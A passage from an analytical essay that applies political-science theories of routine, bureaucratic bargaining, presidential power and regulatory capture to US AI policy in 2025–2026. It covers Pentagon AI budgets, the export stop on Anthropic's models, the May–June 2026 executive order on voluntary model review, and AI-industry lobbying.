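The stop therefore used an existing legal power but did not follow an established procedure. Most likely, senior officials decided to act and the available law determined how. Lutnick signed the letter and took part in the talks, but other officials may have mattered as much. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June letter. Some observers suspect that the administration singled out Anthropic because of that quarrel, although Amazon's warning would also be enough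 to explain it.

An improvised decision can also become a routine. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that enforcement decisions become precedents, which eventually work much like a rule that nobody deliberately wrote. Kessler gave this some support when he told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. If the office sends another such letter in a year or two, routine will explain that letter much better than it explains this one.

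### Two theories of the defense budget

Routine should be easier to see in spending, which is recorded every year. During the Cold War, political scientists had two theories of why American defense budgets rose and fell.

One came from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied arms races between the world wars. In Richardson's model, a country's spending changes each year according to

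change = k × (rival's spending) − a × (own spending) + g

Here *k* measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival, *a* measures how much the expense holds it back, and *g* stands for old grievances.

The other theory leaves out the rival. In *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky studied 56 American domestic agencies from 1947 to 1963. They found that simple rules described most of the budgets well. An agency asks for a fixed percentage of what it got the year before, and Congress grants a fixed percentage of the request.

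Charles Ostrom tested an arms-race model against an organizational model in a 1977 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. He wrote each as equations for annual American defense spending, estimated them from Cold War data, and compared how well they accounted for that spending. In the organizational model, the budget passes from the armed services' requests to the president's request and then to Congress. The next year he published a "reactive linkage" model that combined the two. In it, the budget goes through the same steps, but the offices involved also respond to Soviet spending and other outside events.

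When both countries' budgets grow steadily, it is hard to tell whether a government is reacting to its rival or following a budget routine. If the United States and the Soviet Union each spend 100, and the United States adds 15% of Soviet spending to its budget and subtracts 12% of its own, it will spend 100 + 15 − 12 = 103 next year. An official who ignores Soviet spending and adds 3% to last year's budget also gets 103. If Soviet spending grows by 3% every year, the two methods always give the same budget. If Soviet spending jumps to 120, the arms-race rule gives 100 + 18 − 12 = 106, while the official still gets 103. The best test is therefore a sudden change in the rival's spending.

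### The Pentagon's AI budget

The Pentagon's requests to Congress for AI funding appear to change gradually for several years and then jump. The table lists them by U.S. fiscal year, which begins the previous October. The early figures come from Transformer and from Elkind (2023), *Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in 'race to achieve superiority'*, and the 2027 figures come from the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

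| Fiscal year | What the Pentagon requested money for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI | about $800 million |
| 2022 | AI | $874 million |
| 2023 | AI | no figure given |
| 2024 | AI | $1.8 billion |
| 2025 | AI | $1.8 billion |
| 2026 | Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion |
| 2027 | AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| 2027 | Drones and autonomous systems | $53.6 billion |

Totals like these depend heavily on what officials count. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* cites a Congressional Research Service report that put the proposal for 2021 at $2.5 billion, three times Transformer's figure. The $13.4 billion for 2026 partly reflects relabelling, since the Pentagon had never before given autonomy its own category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Most of it was for drones and other uncrewed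 aircraft, which the Pentagon had been buying for years.

The Pentagon's flat AI request for fiscal 2025 is the clearest example of a budget set by routine. Officials drew it up after ChatGPT had made AI famous, and Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, spoke of China's rapid military modernization when presenting it. But in June 2023 Congress and Biden had agreed to cap federal spending in return for suspending the debt limit. DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn't request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024) reports that the department kept its AI request flat because of the cap, so the debt-limit deal influenced the amount more than the AI race did.

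Federal spending on AI research also changed little. NITRD, the program that coordinates the government's computing research, reports that AI spending fell about 5%, from $3.12 billion in fiscal 2023 to $2.98 billion in fiscal 2024. ChatGPT was released two months into fiscal 2023, so 2024 was the first full fiscal year after its release. For fiscal 2025, the agencies requested $3.32 billion.

### The jump of 2027

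Routine cannot explain the Pentagon's budget request for 2027. It included $46 billion for AI infrastructure, mainly the Pentagon's own computing centers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that this program received no money in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon also requested up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in 2026.

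DeepSeek's R1 is the obvious candidate for the shock behind this jump, but it came out in January 2025, fifteen months before the request. At the press briefing, officials cited Ukraine, not R1, to explain the drone money, because both sides there now change their drones within weeks. The AI infrastructure money is more closely connected to rivalry, since the Pentagon's document includes the phrase "enduring strategic advantage", but the department would probably use that phrase for any large purchase.

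The evidence for an identifiable actor is better. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) opens with a statement Trump made on 7 January 2026, in which he says "I have determined" that the 2027 military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Routine adjustments to last year's figure would not produce a 50% rise. The administration also went around the budget routine by keeping $350 billion of the request, including all the money for AI infrastructure and drones, out of the normal yearly process. It asked Congress to pass that part through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The figures are still only requests, and Congress can cut them.

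Some older habits persist even here. In the same document, the Pentagon complains that its offices have been buying "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of AI chips ad hoc. This is roughly what Simon would have expected from a large organization in which each office solves its own part of the problem.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that the same process produces both long periods of small policy change and rare large jumps. Agencies handle an issue quietly until outside pressure forces it onto the leaders' agenda, and policy then changes sharply. This describes the Pentagon's AI requests well. But because the theory allows for both small and large changes, it is hard to refute unless it also predicts when the jumps will come, which it generally does not.

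### Old laboratories and private money

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. He ordered the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. The government had built several of these laboratories for the Manhattan Project, and they already ran some of the world's fastest computers.

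The Energy Department had also proposed a similar program in 2024, under Biden, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology. The Genesis Mission fits the organizational explanation better than the stop on Anthropic's models does, because an agency had a plan ready, and a new president who wanted to announce something large renamed it and gave it much more attention. But an executive order cannot provide new funding, so the mission's future depends largely on the yearly budgets Congress passes.

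Public spending is also a small part of the American effort. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1 appeared, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House that they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. They had been planning it for months, so R1 can't have prompted it. Transformer puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI alone at $13 billion, about four times what the federal agencies requested for AI research in 2025. A government that leaves most of the building to companies can keep its own budgets routine while the country races. Slow federal budgets are therefore weak evidence against structural competition, and a government's most important race decisions may be about permits, rules and exports, which cost it little.

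### Quick orders and slow repeals

Routines can produce a strange policy, but they should produce it consistently, so they explain sudden reversals poorly. Trump revoked Biden's order on safe AI within hours of taking office, and an agency's routines could not have changed that quickly. If the person close to Anthropic is right, the government also approved Fable 5 and stopped it three days later.

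Leaders can also stop routines. BIS routinely adds names to its blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. By July 2026 it had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Washington research group cited by S&P Global. Trump agreed the truce with Xi in October 2025. The timing suggests that the White House did not want to provoke China, but BIS has not said so.

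Routines matter most in determining what a leader can do quickly and how long the rest takes. Lutnick could stop a model in an afternoon because the letter already existed as a tool. Formal rules take much longer to change, even when everyone in charge agrees. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, and never enforced it. But the rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until a paragraph in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed it.

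## Bargaining inside government

Old tools limit what officials can do in a hurry, but they do not determine which official gets to act. In 2026 several senior people in Washington thought overseeing frontier AI was at least partly their job, and they disagreed about how much oversight there should be. The bureaucratic bargaining explanation attributes the resulting policy to who took part in that argument and how it ended.

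### Players, posts and channels

To explain a decision this way, an analyst first has to identify the players, the people whose support or opposition can change the outcome. Each player has a stake, which often comes with their post. For example, a treasury secretary worries about banks and a general about weapons. Allison described this with a Washington saying, "where you stand depends on where you sit." Players also differ in their access to the leader, and a friend whose calls the president takes may have more access than a cabinet member.

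The analyst also needs to know the channel, meaning the regular steps that turn a proposal into government action, because it determines how many people can stop the proposal. A bill can fail in committee or in either chamber of Congress, or the president can veto it. An executive order needs only the president's signature. Dozens of officials may comment on the draft, but an opponent has to persuade only the president, and can do so at the last minute.

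### McNamara's missile defense

The classic study of such bargaining is a 1972 article in *World Politics* by Morton Halperin, a political scientist who had worked in the Pentagon under Robert McNamara. Halperin tried to explain an odd speech that McNamara gave in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. McNamara spent most of it arguing that the United States should not build a defense against Soviet missiles, because the Soviets would build more missiles to get through it. Near the end he announced that the country would build a small missile defense against China anyway, on grounds he called "marginal".

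Halperin explained the contradiction by looking at what the main players wanted:

- The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted a large system against the Soviet Union, and several powerful senators agreed with them.
- McNamara wanted no system at all.
- President Lyndon Johnson faced an election in 1968. He did not want an open break with McNamara or with the Chiefs, and the Republicans could have accused him of allowing a gap in missile defenses, much as Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

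The question came up in the yearly defense budget, so Johnson could not put it off indefinitely. In January 1967 he asked Congress for money for the system but promised to try first to negotiate limits with Moscow. In June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, showed no interest in limits at a summit in New Jersey, and Johnson lost his reason for waiting. The small system gave the Chiefs a program they expected to enlarge. McNamara kept it small and used the announcement to argue against anything bigger, and Johnson could deny that there was a gap.

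Competition explains part of this, since the Soviets were building a defense around Moscow and China had tested its first hydrogen bomb in June. But if the Soviet system had forced the United States to respond, we would expect the American system to be aimed at the Soviet Union. The bargain explains why the United States built something its defense secretary had just argued against. Halperin may not have needed so many players, though. Johnson could have sided with McNamara but chose not to, largely for electoral reasons, so his choice alone could explain most of what happened. Halperin also worked for one of the players, which may have affected his view of how little freedom McNamara had.

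### Who wanted what in May 2026

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, inviting companies to let the government test new models, grew out of alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Sacks had left his White House post in late March, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had taken over his role and worried more about security than he did.

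Bessent soon clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates the government's defenses against hackers. Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to protect banks and infrastructure, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

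Officials also disagreed about who should test the models. The Commerce Department already ran a testing center and wanted to keep the lead, but the intelligence agencies wanted the lead for themselves, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might review AI models much as it reviews new drugs. Wiles answered on social media that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

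The table compares what some of the players wanted with what one would expect from their posts.

| Player | Post | Position in May and June | Does the post explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Wanted the order signed | Yes, he feared attacks on banks |
| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff | Wanted voluntary early access to models | Partly |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Took little part | Yes, his department already had early access |
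| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Wanted the Pentagon to get models early | Yes |
| David Sacks | Outside adviser | Disliked the order | No, he held the same views in office |

Most of this comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and the accounts do not always match. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, put Michael and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, among those who wanted tighter limits. By October, Axios placed Michael with Sacks among those wary of new rules. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* suggests a simpler explanation, that Michael mainly cared about early access for the Pentagon. Someone with that aim could support a review one month and resist a slowdown another.

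### The morning of 21 May

The May draft order would have let AI companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, and the draft stated that it did not authorize a mandatory licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, thought it about as modest as such an order could be. Officials from several departments had negotiated the wording for weeks.

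On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It called off the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some guests were already flying to Washington.

Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to one official, who said he "derailed it". Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg and xAI chief Elon Musk also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review would work like a licence in practice, that it would slow the release of American models, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week he had attended official briefings on the order and reportedly indicated he would not oppose it.

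The callers did not speak for the whole industry. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, and Kahn reports that Anthropic had also indicated support. But Semafor also reports that the callers had sympathizers inside government, at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office.

Trump gave reporters a different kind of reason, saying that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He added that the order "could've been a blocker", The Hill's *Trump's last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026) reported.

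### Twelve days later

Wiles took charge of reviving the order, with help from Bessent and Cairncross. An official told WIRED that "resolving the infighting only matters if it gets Trump to yes."

According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* (2026), executives at several of the largest AI companies then told the administration that their models would keep getting more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever. Officials redrafted it over the weekend. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump concluded that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window, and approved the order that night. He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

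Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the June text was nearly identical to the draft Politico had published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences in its analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order shortened the window from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and formally added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and formerly Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks perhaps "won the battle" of delaying the order but "lost the war", since Trump signed practically the same document.

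In both versions the Treasury runs the new clearinghouse for software flaws. A puzzled industry source told Axios that the homeland security department's cyber agency and the Commerce Department's standards institute normally lead such work. Rivalry with China does not explain the choice of the Treasury, and routine practice would have given the job to one of the usual offices. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, links the choice partly to Bessent's own dealings with AI companies in the preceding months. The choice is some of the best evidence for bargaining in the episode, because the other explanations would not lead us to expect it.

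### What changed, if China did not

Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for the cancellation, but accounts of the next twelve days mention no Chinese release or policy that altered that lead. If his reason was good on 21 May, it was still good on 2 June, so something in Washington must have changed.

The obvious possible explanation is the length of the wait in the text. Graylin put the American lead over the best Chinese models at two or three months that spring, so a 90-day wait could have used up the whole lead, while a 30-day wait would have used a third to a half of it. A president who cared only about competition with China might reasonably reject the first and accept the second.

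This is probably the strongest argument that competition was the cause, but it holds only if each day of review is a day lost from the race. Companies can keep training their next model while the government tests the last one, so a delayed release hurts their sales and user numbers more than it hurts the country's technical ability. The review was also voluntary, and 90 days was the maximum. If the length worried Trump, he could have asked for a shorter review at any point in the drafting. One of Sacks's objections, that a later president could make the review compulsory, applied just as much to the June version.

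One practical reason to shorten the review window had nothing to do with China. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which companies released six frontier models. At that pace, the government would have about six reviews under way at any time if each took the full 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

The timing of the calls suggests that they mattered, but how strongly depends on how likely Trump was to turn against the order that day without them. As a rough calculation, suppose he would have turned against it anyway, and was equally likely to do so on any of the 20 working days before the ceremony. The chance that he did so on the day of the calls is then 1 in 20. Starting from even odds, that makes it about 95% likely that the calls were responsible. But a president may look hard at an order only when he is about to sign it, and the callers rang that day because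 the signing was near. If half of all second thoughts come on the last day, the probability falls to 67%.

The officials who blamed Sacks had just lost an argument to him, so they had a reason to say that an outsider had gone behind their backs. But invitations had gone out and executives were already in the air, which suggests that the White House expected Trump to sign. Without the calls he probably would have signed, and the United States would have had a 90-day window from 21 May.

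The calls delayed the order by twelve days and cut up to 60 days from the review. The review survived, which suggests that there was stronger pressure for it, most likely from Mythos. Tech Brew points out that much of what officials were considering had been part of the Biden-era rules that Trump revoked, so a Democratic president would very likely have done at least as much. Almost any government might have created a review of this kind once a model could hack so well, but the pressure would have come from the technology, not from China.

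### The August draft and the October task force

Lutnick's standing rose sharply in June after he signed the letter that stopped Anthropic's models. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official said. Before then, according to Axios, some people had thought he was out of favor because of his television interviews and his weak grasp of his department's responsibilities.

In August officials circulated a draft order to create a body that would oversee frontier AI companies and be run by them. It was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. The draft soon stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported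 in early September that officials were still debating the idea and that Sacks opposed any new regulator because a "thicket of laws" already covered AI. A White House official had meanwhile told Reuters that the United States would press other countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

Curi was reporting on a meeting in North Carolina of ministers from the G20, a group of large economies. The Commerce Department and the White House science office co-hosted it while competing behind the scenes for influence over AI policy. Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, interviewed Musk by video. Lutnick hosted the next day's guests, and he told Axios that he had wanted people to come only in person. A White House spokesperson dismissed talk of a rift as "fake news". The quarrel over guests is minor, but the offices also differed in power, since the Commerce Department could issue rules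 and the science office could not.

*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, reports that by mid-September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to work out possible limits on AI. Yet the administration had not published even its framework for reviewing models, which it had finished by early August. We would expect so few results if officials could block each other but no one could win, or if the president did not want rules and let his staff talk.

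On 4 October, days after hosting AI executives who had signed a voluntary safety accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), which does not mention Bessent, Lutnick or Cairncross. News outlets disagreed about who was in charge. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Ferguson as joint head with Clayton, while *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called Kupor a co-chair.

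The group has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027. One of its purposes is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Curi describes its job as reconciling two camps, with Bessent and Wiles favoring some oversight and Sacks and Michael wary of it. With the midterm elections a month away, the group could be a sincere attempt to settle the dispute or a way to postpone it until after the vote.

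Bargaining over who does the work can go on long after the president signs an order. Curi also reports that the Commerce Department was by then managing the voluntary reviews and had carried them out for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The June order had given the leading role to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and had listed the commerce secretary only as someone to consult. The Commerce Department therefore appears to have gained much of the role that the order gave to others, probably because it already had the testing staff.

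### Wiles leaves

On 6 November, three days after the midterms, Trump announced that Wiles was moving to a different role (Phillips 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). Stephen Miller, another close adviser, replaced her as chief of staff (Barmann 2026, *Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House*). For eight months Wiles had coordinated the many agencies involved in AI policy, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler". The task force was supposed to report to her and Trump, but she left the post just over a quarter of the way through its 120 days.

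The administration was losing other officials besides Wiles. Sriram Krishnan, who had worked on AI policy with Sacks, planned to leave by the end of June. In May, Alexandra Seymour, a senior policy official under Cairncross, was about to leave, according to Nextgov's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026). Axios reported in June that Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, also planned to leave.

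Wiles's departure makes it possible to test whether the chief of staff mattered without relying on anonymous accounts. If she did, the push for oversight should weaken or change direction under Miller, even if China does nothing new. If only Trump mattered, the task force should recommend roughly what it would have recommended to Wiles. The test is imperfect because Trump replaced her just after the midterms, and the midterms may have changed his own thinking about AI. But readers will be able to compare the task force's report with what Wiles and Bessent were asking for in the summer.

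### A model with too many parts

Bendor and Hammond argued that Allison's bargaining model contains too many ingredients. It includes posts, personalities, skill, deadlines, rules and misunderstandings, and an analyst can emphasize whichever fits the outcome. An analyst could have said that Bessent won if the May order had gone through at 90 days, and could say that the two sides compromised when it came back at 30. Bendor and Hammond also thought the model neglected hierarchy, because a president can give the other bargainers orders.

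Stating the rules of the bargaining exactly helps with the first complaint. Imagine five officials whose ideal review periods are 0, 14, 30, 90 and 90 days, and who each prefer whatever is closest to their ideal. There is no review at present. Their wishes stay the same throughout, but the outcome depends on the procedure:

- If they vote on pairs of proposals and the majority wins, they end up at 30 days, because at least three of them prefer it to any other number.
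- If any one of them can block a change, there is no review, because the official who wants 0 will block it.
- If one of the officials who wants 90 writes the draft and the others can only accept or reject it, the result is just under 60 days. The official who wants 30 would sooner accept 59 days than have no review, but would reject 61.

The example shows that the explanation has to include the channel, because we can't infer the outcome from the officials' preferences alone. Including the channel also makes the theory testable, since an analyst who says that the drafters controlled the outcome should expect a window longer than the middle official wants.

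None of these three procedures was in use in 2026. The staff could draft and advise, but only Trump could decide, and he could change his mind on the day of the decision. The table of players also gives mixed support to the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit. Bessent, Lutnick and Michael wanted roughly what we would expect from their posts. Sacks, who had more effect on the May draft than most cabinet members, wanted the same thing whether or not he held office.

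### The president's own wishes

In a 1972 article in *Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that Allison and his followers had understated the president's power. Presidents choose most of the important players, decide who is consulted, and can overrule or dismiss officials. They lose control mainly of matters they are not paying attention to. Krasner also objected on political grounds that if policy merely emerges from a struggle among departments, no one is responsible for it and voters have no reason to punish the leader.

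Much of what happened in 2026 supports Krasner. Sacks held no full-time government job in May, and had influence because Trump took his call. Trump set aside in one morning weeks of work by several departments. He created the task force, chose who would lead it, and then moved the chief of staff it was meant to report to. His dislike of regulation was well known, and a source told Axios that the delay happened mainly because he "just hates regulation".

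But the president's constant dislike of regulation cannot explain both decisions. It fits the cancellation on 21 May but not the signing of nearly the same text on 2 June. Two officials said that senior aides had persuaded him he could not delay a framework indefinitely. By that account, his advisers changed his mind twice in under two weeks, first toward cancelling and then toward signing.

One version of Krasner's argument does cover both decisions. Trump may have wanted whatever the leading AI companies would tolerate. In that case, he learned from the calls in May that some powerful people in the industry objected, and from his aides on 1 June that enough of them no longer did. His information would have changed, but not his preference. This fits the report that he approved the order once he saw enough support for 30 days. It would also mean that the players were competing to inform him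 more than they were trading concessions, which is a weaker kind of bargaining than Halperin described in 1967. But the cut from 90 days to 30 and the commerce secretary's new place in the text still look like concessions.

Trump's preferences and the calls he received were probably both necessary for the cancellation. The ceremony would probably have gone ahead if Sacks had made the same call to a president who liked regulation, or if Trump had received no calls. Trump and at least one of the callers were therefore identifiable actors in the cancellation, though it is hard to say which caller. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all made similar arguments within about a day, and any one of them might have been enough.

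## Industry influence and capture

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both spoke to Trump shortly before the cancelled signing in May 2026, run companies that build the kind of models the order was meant to cover. Their calls may well have led him to cancel it. But calling this capture also requires showing that the public would have been better off with the order as drafted, which people can dispute even if they agree about the effect of the calls.

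### Oil quotas and national defense

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for itself and gains the most from it, contrary to the usual view that regulation protects the public. He wrote that industries want four main things from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, help against rival products, and fixed prices. Railroads, for example, got help against trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Protecting the roads cannot explain that difference, because a heavy truck does the same damage wherever it stops.

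Stigler's oil example is closer to AI. From 1959 the United States limited oil imports, officially to ensure it had enough domestic oil in a war. The quotas cost Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have served defense more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the profits that the quotas gave to oil companies. He estimated that the companies would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share cash with every new refinery. When an industry defends a policy as national security, one useful test is whether the policy's details suit the security goal or the industry.

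Most people who now use the phrase "regulatory capture" have Stigler's 1971 article in mind, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase.

### A standard of proof

Stigler inferred why a rule existed from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners always finds some. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. Someone who claims capture should therefore:

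- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry tried to bring this about, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the New Rambler's review of the book, calls this definition exceptionally demanding and notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt that any case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry, comes closest. By Stigler's account, the board had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Such a strict test can still be used to compare cases, since the evidence may support one requirement well and another hardly at all.

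Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would be worth 100 to the public, and companies weaken it until it is worth 60. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If the companies instead turned the rule into a barrier against new rivals, worth −20 to the public, that would be strong capture, and the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. AI companies in the United States have often tried to prevent a rule altogether. In those cases, the outcome has to be compared with the rule that would otherwise have passed.

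### Lobbying, sincerity and investment

Companies can influence policy without capturing it. They know more about their models than anyone else does, and officials who never listened to them would write bad rules. If a company shows the government that its model can break into banks, and the government responds sensibly, the company's lobbying has benefited the public.

Sincere persuasion is harder to classify. Carpenter and Moss count a policy as captured only if the industry knowingly pushed it away from the public interest. By this definition, an executive who lobbies against safety testing in the honest belief that it would give China global dominance is not engaged in capture, even if the belief is wrong and the public suffers. The definition seems too lenient for judging how much harm was done. It makes more sense for deciding what to do next, because better evidence might change an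 honest executive's mind but would not change a dishonest one's behavior.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that businesses can influence policy without lobbying because governments depend on them to invest and hire. Officials know that if companies dislike a policy, they may build less, and voters will blame the government for the lost jobs. Officials may therefore drop a rule before any company complains. The result can look like capture, even though the industry only had to be free to invest elsewhere.

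If Lindblom's mechanism explains a decision, no lobbyist or donor was an identifiable actor in it, because almost any government in the same economy would have felt the same pressure. The decision was then nearly forced, but by investors rather than a foreign rival. This pressure is probably stronger on American states than on the federal government, because a company can move a data centre from California to Texas much more easily than it can leave the country.

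### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked experts how companies try to shape American rules on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Nobody they contacted worked at the time for a company that develops such models. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered. Six came up most often:

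| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials toward some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials at private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund university research and researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Hold back facts about their models or release flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
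| Media capture | 7 | Influence press coverage |

The "arms race" with China came up under agenda-setting, as a reason companies gave officials to avoid regulation. Under Stigler's theory, companies would ask for rules that keep competitors out, but most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition, and one of them thought this made little sense because a single training run might cost a billion dollars, which already keeps newcomers out.

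Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and competitiveness in only two. The sample is small, and the interviews took place a year before Trump returned to office, so they are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of what they have achieved.

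In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they searched news coverage of large AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The national interest was among the most common justifications they found. Their list is good evidence that companies act to influence policy, but weaker evidence that the resulting policies were worse for the public, because news reports can seldom establish that.

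Public comments on proposed rules have turned out to be a less important channel for industry influence than critics feared. American agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules, and a company could in principle overwhelm an agency with technical material that only the company understands. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies control what regulators know. However, companies with direct access to the president may not need to submit comments to influence policy.

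### Money and staff

According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Election spending is much larger. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or group that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Transformer reports that it raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would help China gain the lead. Meta started two super PACs of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards.

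Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and $1 million from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. These donors did not all want the same things from the new president, so they probably gave to gain access and goodwill more than to secure any particular policy.

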